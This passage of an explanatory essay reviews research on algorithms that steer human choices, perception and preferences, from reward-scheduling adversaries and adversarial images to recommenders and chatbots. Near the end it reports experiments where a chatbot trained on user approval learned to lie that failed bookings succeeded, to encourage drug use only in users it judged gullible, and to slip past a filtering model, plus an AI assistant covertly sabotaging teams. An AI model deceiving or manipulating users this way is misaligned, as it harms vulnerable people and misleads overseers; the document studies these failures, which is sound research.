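CATIE can pick up patterns such as a box that pays on every third try, which Q-learning can't learn. People seem to pick up such patterns too. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015) found that a model could reproduce the main results of simple learning experiments by assuming that people mostly follow sequences of outcomes and sometimes respond to trends. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* describes a related pattern that Q-learning misses, in which a good outcome can make people less likely to choose the best option in the short term.

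Published accounts of who won the competition seem to conflict. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective, significantly ahead of those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that a program designed from a psychological hunch beat every other entry in both tracks, with 69.8 per cent of choices going to the target.

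The most likely explanation is that CATIE won the static track and the hunch won the dynamic one. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as an account of the static track. Members of the same team write in *Behind RaCaS* that their best static schedule reached about 64 per cent, not significantly different from the static winner's result. The university's announcement doesn't distinguish between the tracks, so this explanation remains an inference.

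Even on this reading, the case for engineering over intuition is weak. The team designed that 64 per cent schedule by intuition, putting the target's rewards early and the other square's rewards in rounds just after a win, when people rarely switch. The winning static schedule scored about 65 per cent, judging by the ranges Shani-Narkiss and his co-authors give for the gap between it and their dynamic program. CATIE therefore barely beat the best intuitive schedule, though it may well have beaten intuitive schedules on average.

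### How a hunch matched a trained adversary

The winning dynamic program was RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). Two doctoral students, Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, got the idea while colleagues were trying out the pair's static schedules. The colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, though there was little to find. The students guessed that people like to feel they understand a pattern, perhaps more than they like the reward.

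For the first 11 rounds, RaCaS rewards every second click on the target. It then moves to every third, fourth and fifth click, before shortening the gap again towards the end. A player who keeps choosing the target can work out each new pattern, but the pattern stops if they try the other square. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, RaCaS returns to an easier pattern. It places the other square's rewards in rounds when the target also has one, so a player waiting for the expected reward misses them, and it leaves any that remain until the end.

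The team entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4 and 69.2 per cent. They were tested on different players and are unlikely to have been equally lucky, so luck probably explains little of their success.

RaCaS players earned about 25 cents in rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by clicking at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 for the rest, because they found more of the rewards that RaCaS had left until the end. The steering therefore cost players only about three cents.

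The results from the two-square game compare as follows.

| Method | Basis | Reacts to the player | Tested on | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on a human learner model | Records of 484 people | Yes | 157 people | 70% |
| RaCaS | A hunch and informal trials | Yes | 262 people | 69.8% |
| Best static schedule by the RaCaS team | Primacy and hidden rewards | No | People in the competition | About 64% |
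| Adversary trained on Q-learners | Simulated Q-learners | Yes | Simulated people | 58.1% |

Human insight did as well as machine learning here, although the two were never tested on the same group of players. This counts against the idea that a trained adversary finds weaknesses that people couldn't. It may be that no method could do much better than 70 per cent in this game, but even then the learner model would have given its owner no power that a couple of observant students didn't have.

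The table also shows that 50 per cent is too low a baseline for judging the trained adversary. A fixed schedule that two people wrote moved players 14 points from an even split without reacting to anything they did, while the adversary moved them 20 points. At most, about 6 of the adversary's 20 points seem to require adjusting to each player.

The advantage of training an adversary is that nobody had to work out how to steer people in each task. The same procedure used records of ordinary play to produce one plan for hiding rewards, one for causing errors and two for repaying investors. That might be useful to a company with plenty of records and many products, even if a clever designer could match the adversary on any one product. People still had to choose the objective and decide what the adversary could control.

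It's also unclear whether RaCaS worked because regularity itself attracts people, as its designers conclude. They concede that they can't separate this from related explanations, such as a feeling of control. RaCaS also hid the other square's rewards, and the trained adversary reached the same score by hiding rewards, though it wasn't instructed to create a regular pattern. So hiding may account for much of the effect. A version of RaCaS that hid rewards equally well but rewarded the target at irregular intervals would help test this.

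In *Learning to Lie* (2025), researchers gave human teams an AI assistant that behaved normally for 10 rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for the next 15. The attack used a hand-built model of human behaviour, based on psychological research, with 12 teams and a model trained on data with 13. Scores fell below the researchers' projections from the first 10 rounds under both attacks, and fell further under the data-driven one. With so few teams, that difference could easily be due to which people were in which team. Because the researchers compared scores with a projection, fatigue or harder later rounds could also explain some of the decline.

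### Steering groups towards cooperation

Other researchers have used almost the same method to benefit the people they steer. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which a planner divides a shared pool of resources among four players. Each player keeps part of their share and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent before it rejoins the pool. If everyone keeps too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

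Simple rules for dividing the pool work badly. If everyone gets an equal share, players can keep everything they receive and rely on others to refill the pool, which usually collapses. Dividing the pool in proportion to what each player last returned penalises this, but a player who receives little can return little, and so receives even less in the next round. Under this rule, 60 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds with at least one player still active, but no game lasted that long with all four still active.

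The team trained recurrent networks to imitate human players, then trained a planner on these virtual players to maximise the total that players kept. With real people, the planner produced about 150 per cent more than the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules, and roughly half the inequality. It often cut off players who returned too little, but only briefly. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner. This rule did equally well, and players liked it more. As with RaCaS, a person could match the trained system, but here only after seeing its strategy.

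McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner to recommend which members of a group should form or break connections during a cooperation game. By the end of the game, members cooperated 77.7 per cent of the time, against 42.8 per cent in groups whose connections never changed. The difference is large, but the samples were small, at 13 and 11 groups respectively. The planner took a conciliatory approach, encouraging uncooperative people to cooperate, whereas earlier strategies had isolated them.

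### When the simulated person is wrong

An adversary trained on a simulated person will exploit whatever the simulation does, including things no real person would do. The learner model that simulates the person was trained only on ordinary play, while the adversary searches for situations that ordinary play rarely produces. This is a particularly difficult form of covariate shift. If the model overestimates how strongly people respond to an unusual sequence of rewards, the adversary's training will favour that sequence.

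The trust game shows how little of a model's training data may be relevant to an adversary's strategy. The learner model had records from 232 people who faced random repayments. If the five levels of repayment were equally likely, only about six of those people (1 in 39) would have received 75 per cent or more in each of the first four rounds. An adversary that spent those rounds building trust would depend on what the model had learned from those six people and what it could infer from the rest.

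The adversaries had less effect on real players than simulations predicted. In the two-square game, people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for the learner model, so the shift from an even split was about a quarter smaller than predicted. In the trust game, the adversaries did only slightly worse with people. Dezfouli and his co-authors suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose records they used for training. Covariate shift would have the same effect, and these results can't separate the two explanations. The researchers had kept their networks small to make covariate shift less of a problem.

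One remedy is to run the adversary on people, add the new records to the training data and repeat. Dezfouli and his co-authors propose such a cycle for designing experiments, and conjecture that it will often converge on the desired behaviour. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* used one to find a popular way of sharing public funds. The researchers trained virtual players on human data, optimised a sharing rule to win the players' votes, put the rule to a vote among real people and used the results to improve the virtual players.

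Koster and his co-authors reduced the problem by collecting several hundred games under many different rules for dividing the pool before they trained their planner. Their virtual players were therefore trained on a wide range of treatment, and they behaved almost exactly like the people in the later experiment. This is good evidence that a learner model can stay accurate while a system is steering people, at least if the training data are varied enough.

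Covariate shift is a smaller obstacle for a company that can keep retraining its model, because its records come to include how users respond in the situations its steering creates. A laboratory that trains an adversary once and then tests it cannot correct the model this way, so the 70 per cent result may understate what a system with continual access to people could do in the same game.

### How far the games resemble ordinary choices

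The stakes in the three adversary experiments were tiny. Participants received 40 cents for taking part, and players in the first and third games could earn a cent for each reward or unit. Someone choosing between two squares has no reason to prefer either and loses very little by choosing badly. The two-square experiments show that a program can create a preference where there was none, but changing one that someone already holds, such as loyalty to a political party, may be much harder.

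The adversary also controlled every reward in the game, and players never saw what was behind the square they didn't choose. The trick of hiding rewards depended on both conditions. If the game had shown both outcomes after each round, players could have counted 25 rewards on each side. A shop can change its own prices, but it can't stop customers from seeing a competitor's prices or asking a friend. Some products do hide the alternatives, however. People scrolling through a feed don't see the posts the ranking left out, so they can't easily tell whether they would have preferred them.

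Neither team followed the players up to see whether the effects lasted. The two-square game lasts only 100 choices. RaCaS's influence grew during most of them, which suggests that players weren't learning to resist it, but they had no reason to suspect they were being steered. Neither team told players about the steering and then tested whether it still worked. The trust game would suit such a test, because its profit-seeking trustee reveals its strategy by sending back nothing in the last round. An investor who met the same trustee again might hand over much less, but nobody in the experiment played a second game.

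## Steering what people see and attend to

The adversaries in the laboratory games steered people by controlling their rewards. An image or a video might influence people earlier, by changing what they look at or what they think they see. Researchers have built models that predict where people look, what they recognise and how their brains respond. These models could reveal weaknesses in perception, just as models of learners revealed weaknesses in how people make choices.

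### Predicting where people look

When people look at a photograph, their eyes jump between spots, pausing briefly at each. An eye tracker records these pauses, called fixations. A gaze-prediction model estimates how likely people are to fixate on each part of an image. Early models relied on contrasts in colour, brightness and the direction of edges. The model in *DeepGaze II* (2016) instead starts with a neural network trained to recognise objects, and learns from recorded fixations which of that network's features attract the eye.

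People tend to look near the middle of any picture, so a model earns credit only for improving on a baseline that includes this tendency but ignores the image. The improvement is called information gain:

information gain = average of log₂(model's probability ÷ baseline's probability)

Both probabilities are for the spots where people looked, and the result is in bits per fixation. A gain of 1 bit means the model typically gave those spots twice the probability that the baseline did.

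People look at different things, so no model can predict every fixation. Researchers estimate the largest achievable gain in prediction by using other people's fixations on an image to predict a new viewer's. DeepGaze II reached 87 per cent of that gain, compared with 56 per cent for its predecessor and 34 per cent for the best model of 2014. So by 2016, a model could predict where someone would look in a new picture nearly as well as other people's fixations could.

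Scores like these usually come from free viewing, in which people look at a picture without a set task. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) describes this as the default in the field. What people are trying to do changes where they look, however. *Task-dependence in scene perception* (2019) gave viewers four tasks and found that DeepGaze II predicted their fixations better in some than in others. Viewers behaved most like free viewers when they had to guess which country a photo showed. Even then, the model gained only about 0.7 bits per fixation over a guess that treated every spot as equally likely, which means it gave the spots where people looked about 1.6 times the probability that the guess did. A shopper looking for the price of milk may therefore be harder to predict than one who is browsing.

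Researchers still compare newer models with a version of DeepGaze. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) describes one such model, which gets sharp detail only at the point where it is looking, as people do, and selects where to look in order to understand the scene. Human-like fixations emerged from that objective, which suggests that gaze is partly a search for information. If so, a designer could attract people's gaze to a spot by making it look informative.

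An advertiser could also generate hundreds of layouts and keep the one that a gaze model predicts will draw the most fixations to the logo. This would probably work to some extent, but the model's accuracy scores come from tests on ordinary photographs, and the winning layout may differ enough from those photographs that the model overrates it.

### Images computed to mislead

A vision network turns the pixels of a photograph into a probability for each category it has learned. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the probability of a chosen wrong category. They can then shift every pixel in that direction, within a fixed limit, and repeat. The result is an adversarial image, which might still look like a bear to a person while the network classifies it as a truck.

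Nobody can do this calculation on a human brain. But an image computed to fool several networks often also fools a network the attacker has never had access to. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such images fool people too. They computed their images against ten networks, after adding a layer that blurred the edges of each picture roughly as the eye does. Then 38 people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted further processing, and chose which of two categories it belonged to.

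In the most informative test, people had to choose between two wrong categories for a picture. For example, they might have to say whether an aeroplane was a cat or a dog, after the researchers had altered the picture to make neural networks favour "dog". The alteration changed pixel values by up to 40 on a scale of 0 to 255. People chose the target category significantly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, but only when they answered quickly.

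People also made more mistakes when the right answer was available and the alteration was up to 32 levels. The researchers compared these images with controls that had the same alteration turned upside down, which added a similar amount of clutter without lining up with the picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which later analysed the same data, put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The alteration may have caused some of this increase by hiding useful details. When Veerabadran's team removed the time limit from the cat-or-dog version, people still made errors on 13.5 per cent of the altered images, compared with 8.9 per cent of the upside-down controls.

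Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, side by side. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. They sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's answers tended to match the networks' classifications. A preference for the clearer or less distorted copy could not explain this, because people chose differently from the same pair depending on the question.

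The effect was small. Across changes of 2 to 16 levels, people picked the same copy as the networks about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With changes of 2 levels, they did so 52 per cent of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the images did so 85.3 per cent of the time. When people had to classify a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The changes affected people's answers mainly when the obvious content of the picture didn't help them choose.

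Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects by computing the changes using a different kind of network, one trained on adversarial images until small changes no longer easily altered its classifications. A change that alters such a network's classification is more likely to involve features that people also use.

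People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab. With the largest changes in the main test, about 90 per cent of answers named a category other than the original. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. The 90 and 60 per cent figures are corrected for random answers. Changes of the same size computed against an ordinary network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a real photograph from the target category. In follow-up tests, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people chose a different category from the original.

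| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | People's answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, neither answer right | 63 or 71 ms | Up to 40 of 255 levels | Target significantly above chance | 50% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired images | Unlimited | Up to 2 levels | Predicted image 52% | 50% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired images | Unlimited | Up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels | Predicted image about 56% on average | 50% |
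| Gaziv and colleagues, nine categories | 200 ms | Equivalent to about 20 levels throughout | Target 60% | 11% |

The changes Gaziv and colleagues made were small only in a technical sense. They limited the distance between the original and altered images to 30, nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs in their collection, which was about 130. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would alter every pixel value by about 20 levels, more than the maximum in Veerabadran's paired images. The change could also be concentrated in part of the picture, adding features of the target animal that people could recognise.

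So someone who answered "dog" may have been describing the altered picture accurately. Participants chose only the best category, so the test can't distinguish a person who mistook a frog for a dog from one who saw a frog with a dog's features drawn over it. These experiments have shown that large changes can have large effects and that changes of a few levels can have tiny ones, but not that changes nobody notices can have the large effects a manipulator would want.

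Researchers also disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate how a machine would label images designed to fool it. In 2020, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly across people and images. They attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, which the short list of answers made easier. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Their criticism applies less to Veerabadran's experiment, because both images came from the same photograph and people's answers changed with the question. However, that experiment also forced people to choose between two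 options.

### Predicting and driving brain responses

Other researchers model what happens in the brain, usually with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* describes evidence that a language model's internal activity as it processes a text can predict a person's brain activity in response to the same text. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose sentences that raised or lowered activity in people's language areas. This is a form of steering, but a sentence may raise activity in these areas just because it is unusual, without being any more persuasive.

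Models of the brain's response to video have improved quickly. In *TRIBE* (2025), d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta trained a network on brain scans of four people who had each watched more than 80 hours of the sitcom *Friends* and several films. The network combines features of the pictures, sound and dialogue to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions. The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.32 for an unseen season of *Friends* and 0.21 for unfamiliar films, with a low of 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film.

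These correlations are low partly because scans are noisy and the same person's response to the same film differs between viewings. TRIBE's average correlation was 54 per cent of the highest achievable with such data. The paper describes this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it is nearer 30 per cent.

Meta's second version, TRIBE v2, draws on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's predictions for people it had not trained on matched the group's average response better than most individuals' own scans did. Further training on up to an hour of one person's scans improved its predictions of that person's responses, but a company is unlikely to have such scans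 of its customers.

A follow-up, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), works backwards through the model to find the visual input that most strongly activates each simulated brain region. Designing a video to produce a particular brain response would require a technique like this, followed by scans to check that real brains respond as the simulated ones do.

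Marketers have taken an interest in TRIBE v2. The Keyword reported in 2026 that such a system could make it possible to evaluate advertisements before any audience sees them, though it noted that Meta had not presented the model as an advertising tool. The researchers say that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't yet model behaviour.

One test of the marketing idea found no sign that it works. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran TRIBE on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They compared the overall strength of the predicted brain response with YouTube's record of which moments people replay most. Because viewers often replay openings regardless of content, they corrected for each moment's position in the video. The remaining correlation was 0.058, which was not significantly different from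 zero or from the 0.040 they got from loudness alone.

A more flexible method, trained to predict replays from the simulated brain response, reached a much higher correlation of 0.47, but Sahu and Pandey got the same figure without the brain model by predicting the average replay pattern of the other videos. After a stricter correction for position, the flexible method's correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions fitted unrelated videos just as well as the right one. A company selling "brain-based" scores for advertisements could easily make the same mistake of crediting a brain model for patterns that many videos share.

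The study was too small to rule out a true correlation of less than about 0.1. All the videos were already popular, and the analysis left out the nucleus accumbens, a reward area deep in the brain. People may also replay a moment because they missed something, not because it gripped them.

### From a changed percept to a changed decision

Measured brain activity has a better record of predicting behaviour than simulated activity. Sahu and Pandey describe earlier work in which activity in reward areas, averaged over a whole song or crowdfunding appeal, helped predict which would succeed with the wider public. Similar activity predicted which newspaper articles people would share. These results show that brain responses can help forecast decisions, but not that they cause them. A good song may both excite the reward areas and sell well, and exciting those areas in some other way might not increase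 sales.

In the experiments with adversarial images, people reported what a picture showed or resembled, and nothing they cared about depended on the answer. The experiments found changes in perception and brain responses, but they don't show that altered images can change decisions of this kind. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem more trustworthy and so affect an election. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues raised the same possibility, but said that they had not tested practical consequences and that it remained unknown whether such changes could affect an impression like trust.

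Even if they could, the effect would probably shrink at each further step. Suppose an altered photograph made an extra 2 viewers in 100 judge one candidate more trustworthy, and one in ten of those viewers therefore changed their vote. The photograph would shift 2 votes in 1,000. That could decide a very close election, and Veerabadran and colleagues are right that a weak effect on individuals can be reliable across a population. The influence would also clearly be hidden, since voters who noticed the alteration at all would take it for noise. Both numbers are invented, because none of these experiments measured either step.

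An experimenter could measure the effects on both perception and choice by randomly assigning people to see a candidate's photograph altered to look either more or less trustworthy. Everyone would then rate the candidate and choose between that candidate and a rival, ideally with something at stake. If the ratings changed but the choices didn't, the weakness would be confined to perception.

A company that can test pictures directly on its customers, as Upworthy tested headlines, has less need for a perception model. Sales already reflect any effect a picture has through attention or perception, so the model would mainly help suggest which pictures to test.

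## Systems that learn to exploit users without being told to

A video app that scores a point for every click can raise its score by finding more of what its users already like, by changing what they like, or by showing them things they find hard to resist and later regret watching. The score doesn't record which of these raised it, so a program that learns by trial and error will tend to use whatever works, even if nobody at the company intended it.

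Companies reward reactions because they need something a program can predict. Social media platforms earn advertising revenue by keeping people entertained, but as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal doesn't help them choose which post to show next. Reactions to a single post are much easier to predict. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes.

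### How changing a user can earn more clicks

Suppose a user clicks on half of the cookery videos an app offers and 30 per cent of the angry political ones. If the app offers two cookery videos, it will get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click on average. But if one political video stirs the user up enough to raise their chance of clicking on the next one to 80 per cent, two political videos will get 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks.

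A program trained to maximise only the next click would start with a cookery video. One trained to maximise total clicks would start with politics, even though the user currently likes it less, because the higher chance of a click on the second political video more than makes up for the lower chance on the first. The user also becomes more predictable. A prediction of whether they would click on a cookery video would be right only half the time, but a prediction that they will click on the second political video would be right 80% of the time.

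The more videos the program plans for, the less the user's taste has to change for politics to get more clicks than cookery. With two videos, politics gets more only if the first one raises the later click rate above 70 per cent. With 30 videos, cookery gets 15 clicks, and politics gets more if the first video raises the later rate to 51 per cent.

The same training would produce the same strategy if the political videos were replaced with piano lessons. Suppose the user clicks on 30 per cent of the lessons at first, but 80 per cent after discovering that they enjoy playing. The total is again 1.1 clicks. Most people would call the piano lessons a good recommendation and the political videos a bad one, but the reward is the same for both.

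### What programs learned to do to simulated users

Several teams have tested whether learning programs find such strategies. The three studies below all used simulated users designed to change in response to recommendations. The results therefore show what programs do if people can be changed in these ways, but not whether people can be.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a program to recommend 30 posts to each user, choosing each post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The most left-wing user in training clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on posts from their own.

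The program, a Q-learner, spent roughly the first quarter of each session identifying the user's political side. For the next quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't become polarised in this simulation, and the program mostly showed them what they already liked.

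Polarising the user can substantially increase clicks. Showing the most left-wing user only left-wing posts would earn 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise that user's click rate on left-wing posts to the researchers' cap of 75 per cent, those eight would earn 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing posts would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

However, a much simpler program earned about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then used only the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their Q-learner settled on polarising people every time they retrained it, even though a safer strategy was available. The comparison is not entirely clear, because the simpler program would have shown about three posts from the opposing side by chance, and the polarisation they caused may account for some of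 its clicks.

One safeguard against programs learning to change their users is to reward them only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how this can fail in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would raise a program's score but the training gives the program no way to learn this. A program rewarded only for the next click would get more clicks later by changing its users, but its training doesn't connect those clicks to the earlier recommendation.

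The researchers tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs half a point now but adds a full point to the next reward. A program trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and under a standard training method it almost always did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The programs then often learned to cooperate, although each copy's own training still counted only the immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate raised their own later scores, so they were more likely to survive selection.

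The same thing could happen at a company that never trains a program to optimize for anything beyond the next click. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test ranking algorithms against each other to find those that best keep people coming back. If each version serves the same users throughout a weeks-long test, a version that has changed its users so that they visit more often will win, and the engineers would then have selected for changing users without knowing it.

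Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and where users visited less often when the articles didn't interest them. Selecting among copies of the program produced more accurate predictions of users' clicks, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of visitors faster. The site usually ended up with a single type of user. At the same level of accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training only when the programs were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that a program has to predict people fairly well before it can benefit from changing them.

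As a remedy, the researchers rotated the copies among separate groups of users so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the cooperation game but not on the simulated news site.

### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed to measure how a recommender would change people before anyone deploys it. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, and uses it to predict how their tastes would develop under a new recommender. It then compares those tastes with a reference:

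shift = total of (value of chosen items to the new tastes − value of the same items to the reference tastes)

The shift in users' tastes is large if they end up enjoying things that would have meant little to them otherwise. It is measured against both the tastes they started with and the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations, which are a rough substitute for having no recommender.

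The team tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes. The table shows how much value users got from the recommendations they received, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next reaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
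| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender easily achieved the highest engagement (first column), the only measure a company would normally see. But its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. Even the next-reaction recommender shifted users' tastes somewhat in the same direction. The penalty prevented most of this shift, but engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised long-term recommender. The researchers call this reduction slight, but it would give a company a strong reason to leave the penalty out.

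These figures come from recommenders trained with exact knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes change, which nobody has for real people. The researchers also trained recommenders on their learned model of those users. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score across the three measures as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, probably because of covariate shift again.

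Neither reference separates good changes from bad ones, so the penalty could also discourage the piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. They also say they chose a setting where a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that not every real setting will be like this.

### When people click on what they don't want

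A system can exploit people without changing their tastes if they already do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically watches the next one; otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stop.

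Let p be the chance that a video triggers the next one in this way. If each video has the same chance, then once the user has seen as many videos as they wanted, the average number of further videos is:

unwanted videos = p / (1 − p)

Suppose a user wants to watch ten videos on average. Each wanted video is worth 1.5 units to them, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and every video takes up time worth 1 unit.

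| Chance that a video triggers the next | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 19 | −4 |
| 50%, with better videos | 13 | 14 | 5.5 |

As the videos become harder to resist, the user watches more and benefits less. At 90 per cent, the user would be better off never opening the app, and someone who realises this will delete it. A company that tracked only viewing time would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left. Better videos can also lengthen the average session to 14, but they leave the user with a net benefit of 5.5 instead of 1. The company can't tell from viewing time alone whether its videos have become better or just harder to resist.

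The platform in this model is designed to benefit its users, regardless of advertising revenue. It fails them only because it assumes that people want whatever they watch. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to prevent exploitation.

Some evidence suggests that people use social media more than is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave it up for a while seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. The model would predict this if much of the use were impulsive. But the same results could occur if people deliberately chose to use social media and misjudged how it would make them feel, so they don't establish a failure of self-control.

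### Language models trained on users' approval

Unlike a feed, which can only choose from existing posts, a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those rated thumbs up and fewer like those rated thumbs down.

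In the first experiments, all the simulated users were susceptible, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give poor ratings when told of the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

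The researchers then used therapy-style conversations about personal problems in which only some users were susceptible. The text given to the chatbot implied that these users were gullible or relied on it too much, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users in harmful behaviour such as drug use while giving the rest appropriate advice.

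So few vulnerable users were enough because the chatbot could distinguish them from everyone else. Encouraging drug use in all users would gain approval from 2 in 100 and lose it from the other 98, while encouraging it only in those 2 would lose none. Being rare therefore doesn't protect vulnerable people from this kind of training if something they write reveals their vulnerability. Williams and his co-authors report that the targeting persisted when the text no longer described the susceptible users as gullible. Real conversations don't come with descriptions of the user's character, but a chatbot that remembers months of them may have similar information.

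Neither of the main remedies worked reliably. The researchers mixed in standard examples of safe behaviour, up to three-quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so it could give developers false confidence. They also had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead steer users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

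These experiments date from 2024 and involved no real users. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, but all the models tested are far weaker than the chatbots people use in 2026. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but its safe behaviour might also be harder to train away. Williams and colleagues cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on human ratings led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That result supports the basic mechanism, though the harm was much milder than encouraging drug use.

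The training covered conversations of only one or two exchanges. Optimising over as many as ten made training unstable and didn't increase the harmful behaviour much. The chatbot therefore needed only to learn what each kind of user would approve of straight away, without the kind of long-term plan that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used.

### What happens in real feeds

People are particularly likely to share posts about their political opponents. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. An algorithm that promotes whatever people share could therefore learn to promote hostility. But feeds might be hostile simply because people choose to follow hostile accounts. Studies of YouTube, for example, found that viewers often reached extreme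 channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier blamed its recommendations.

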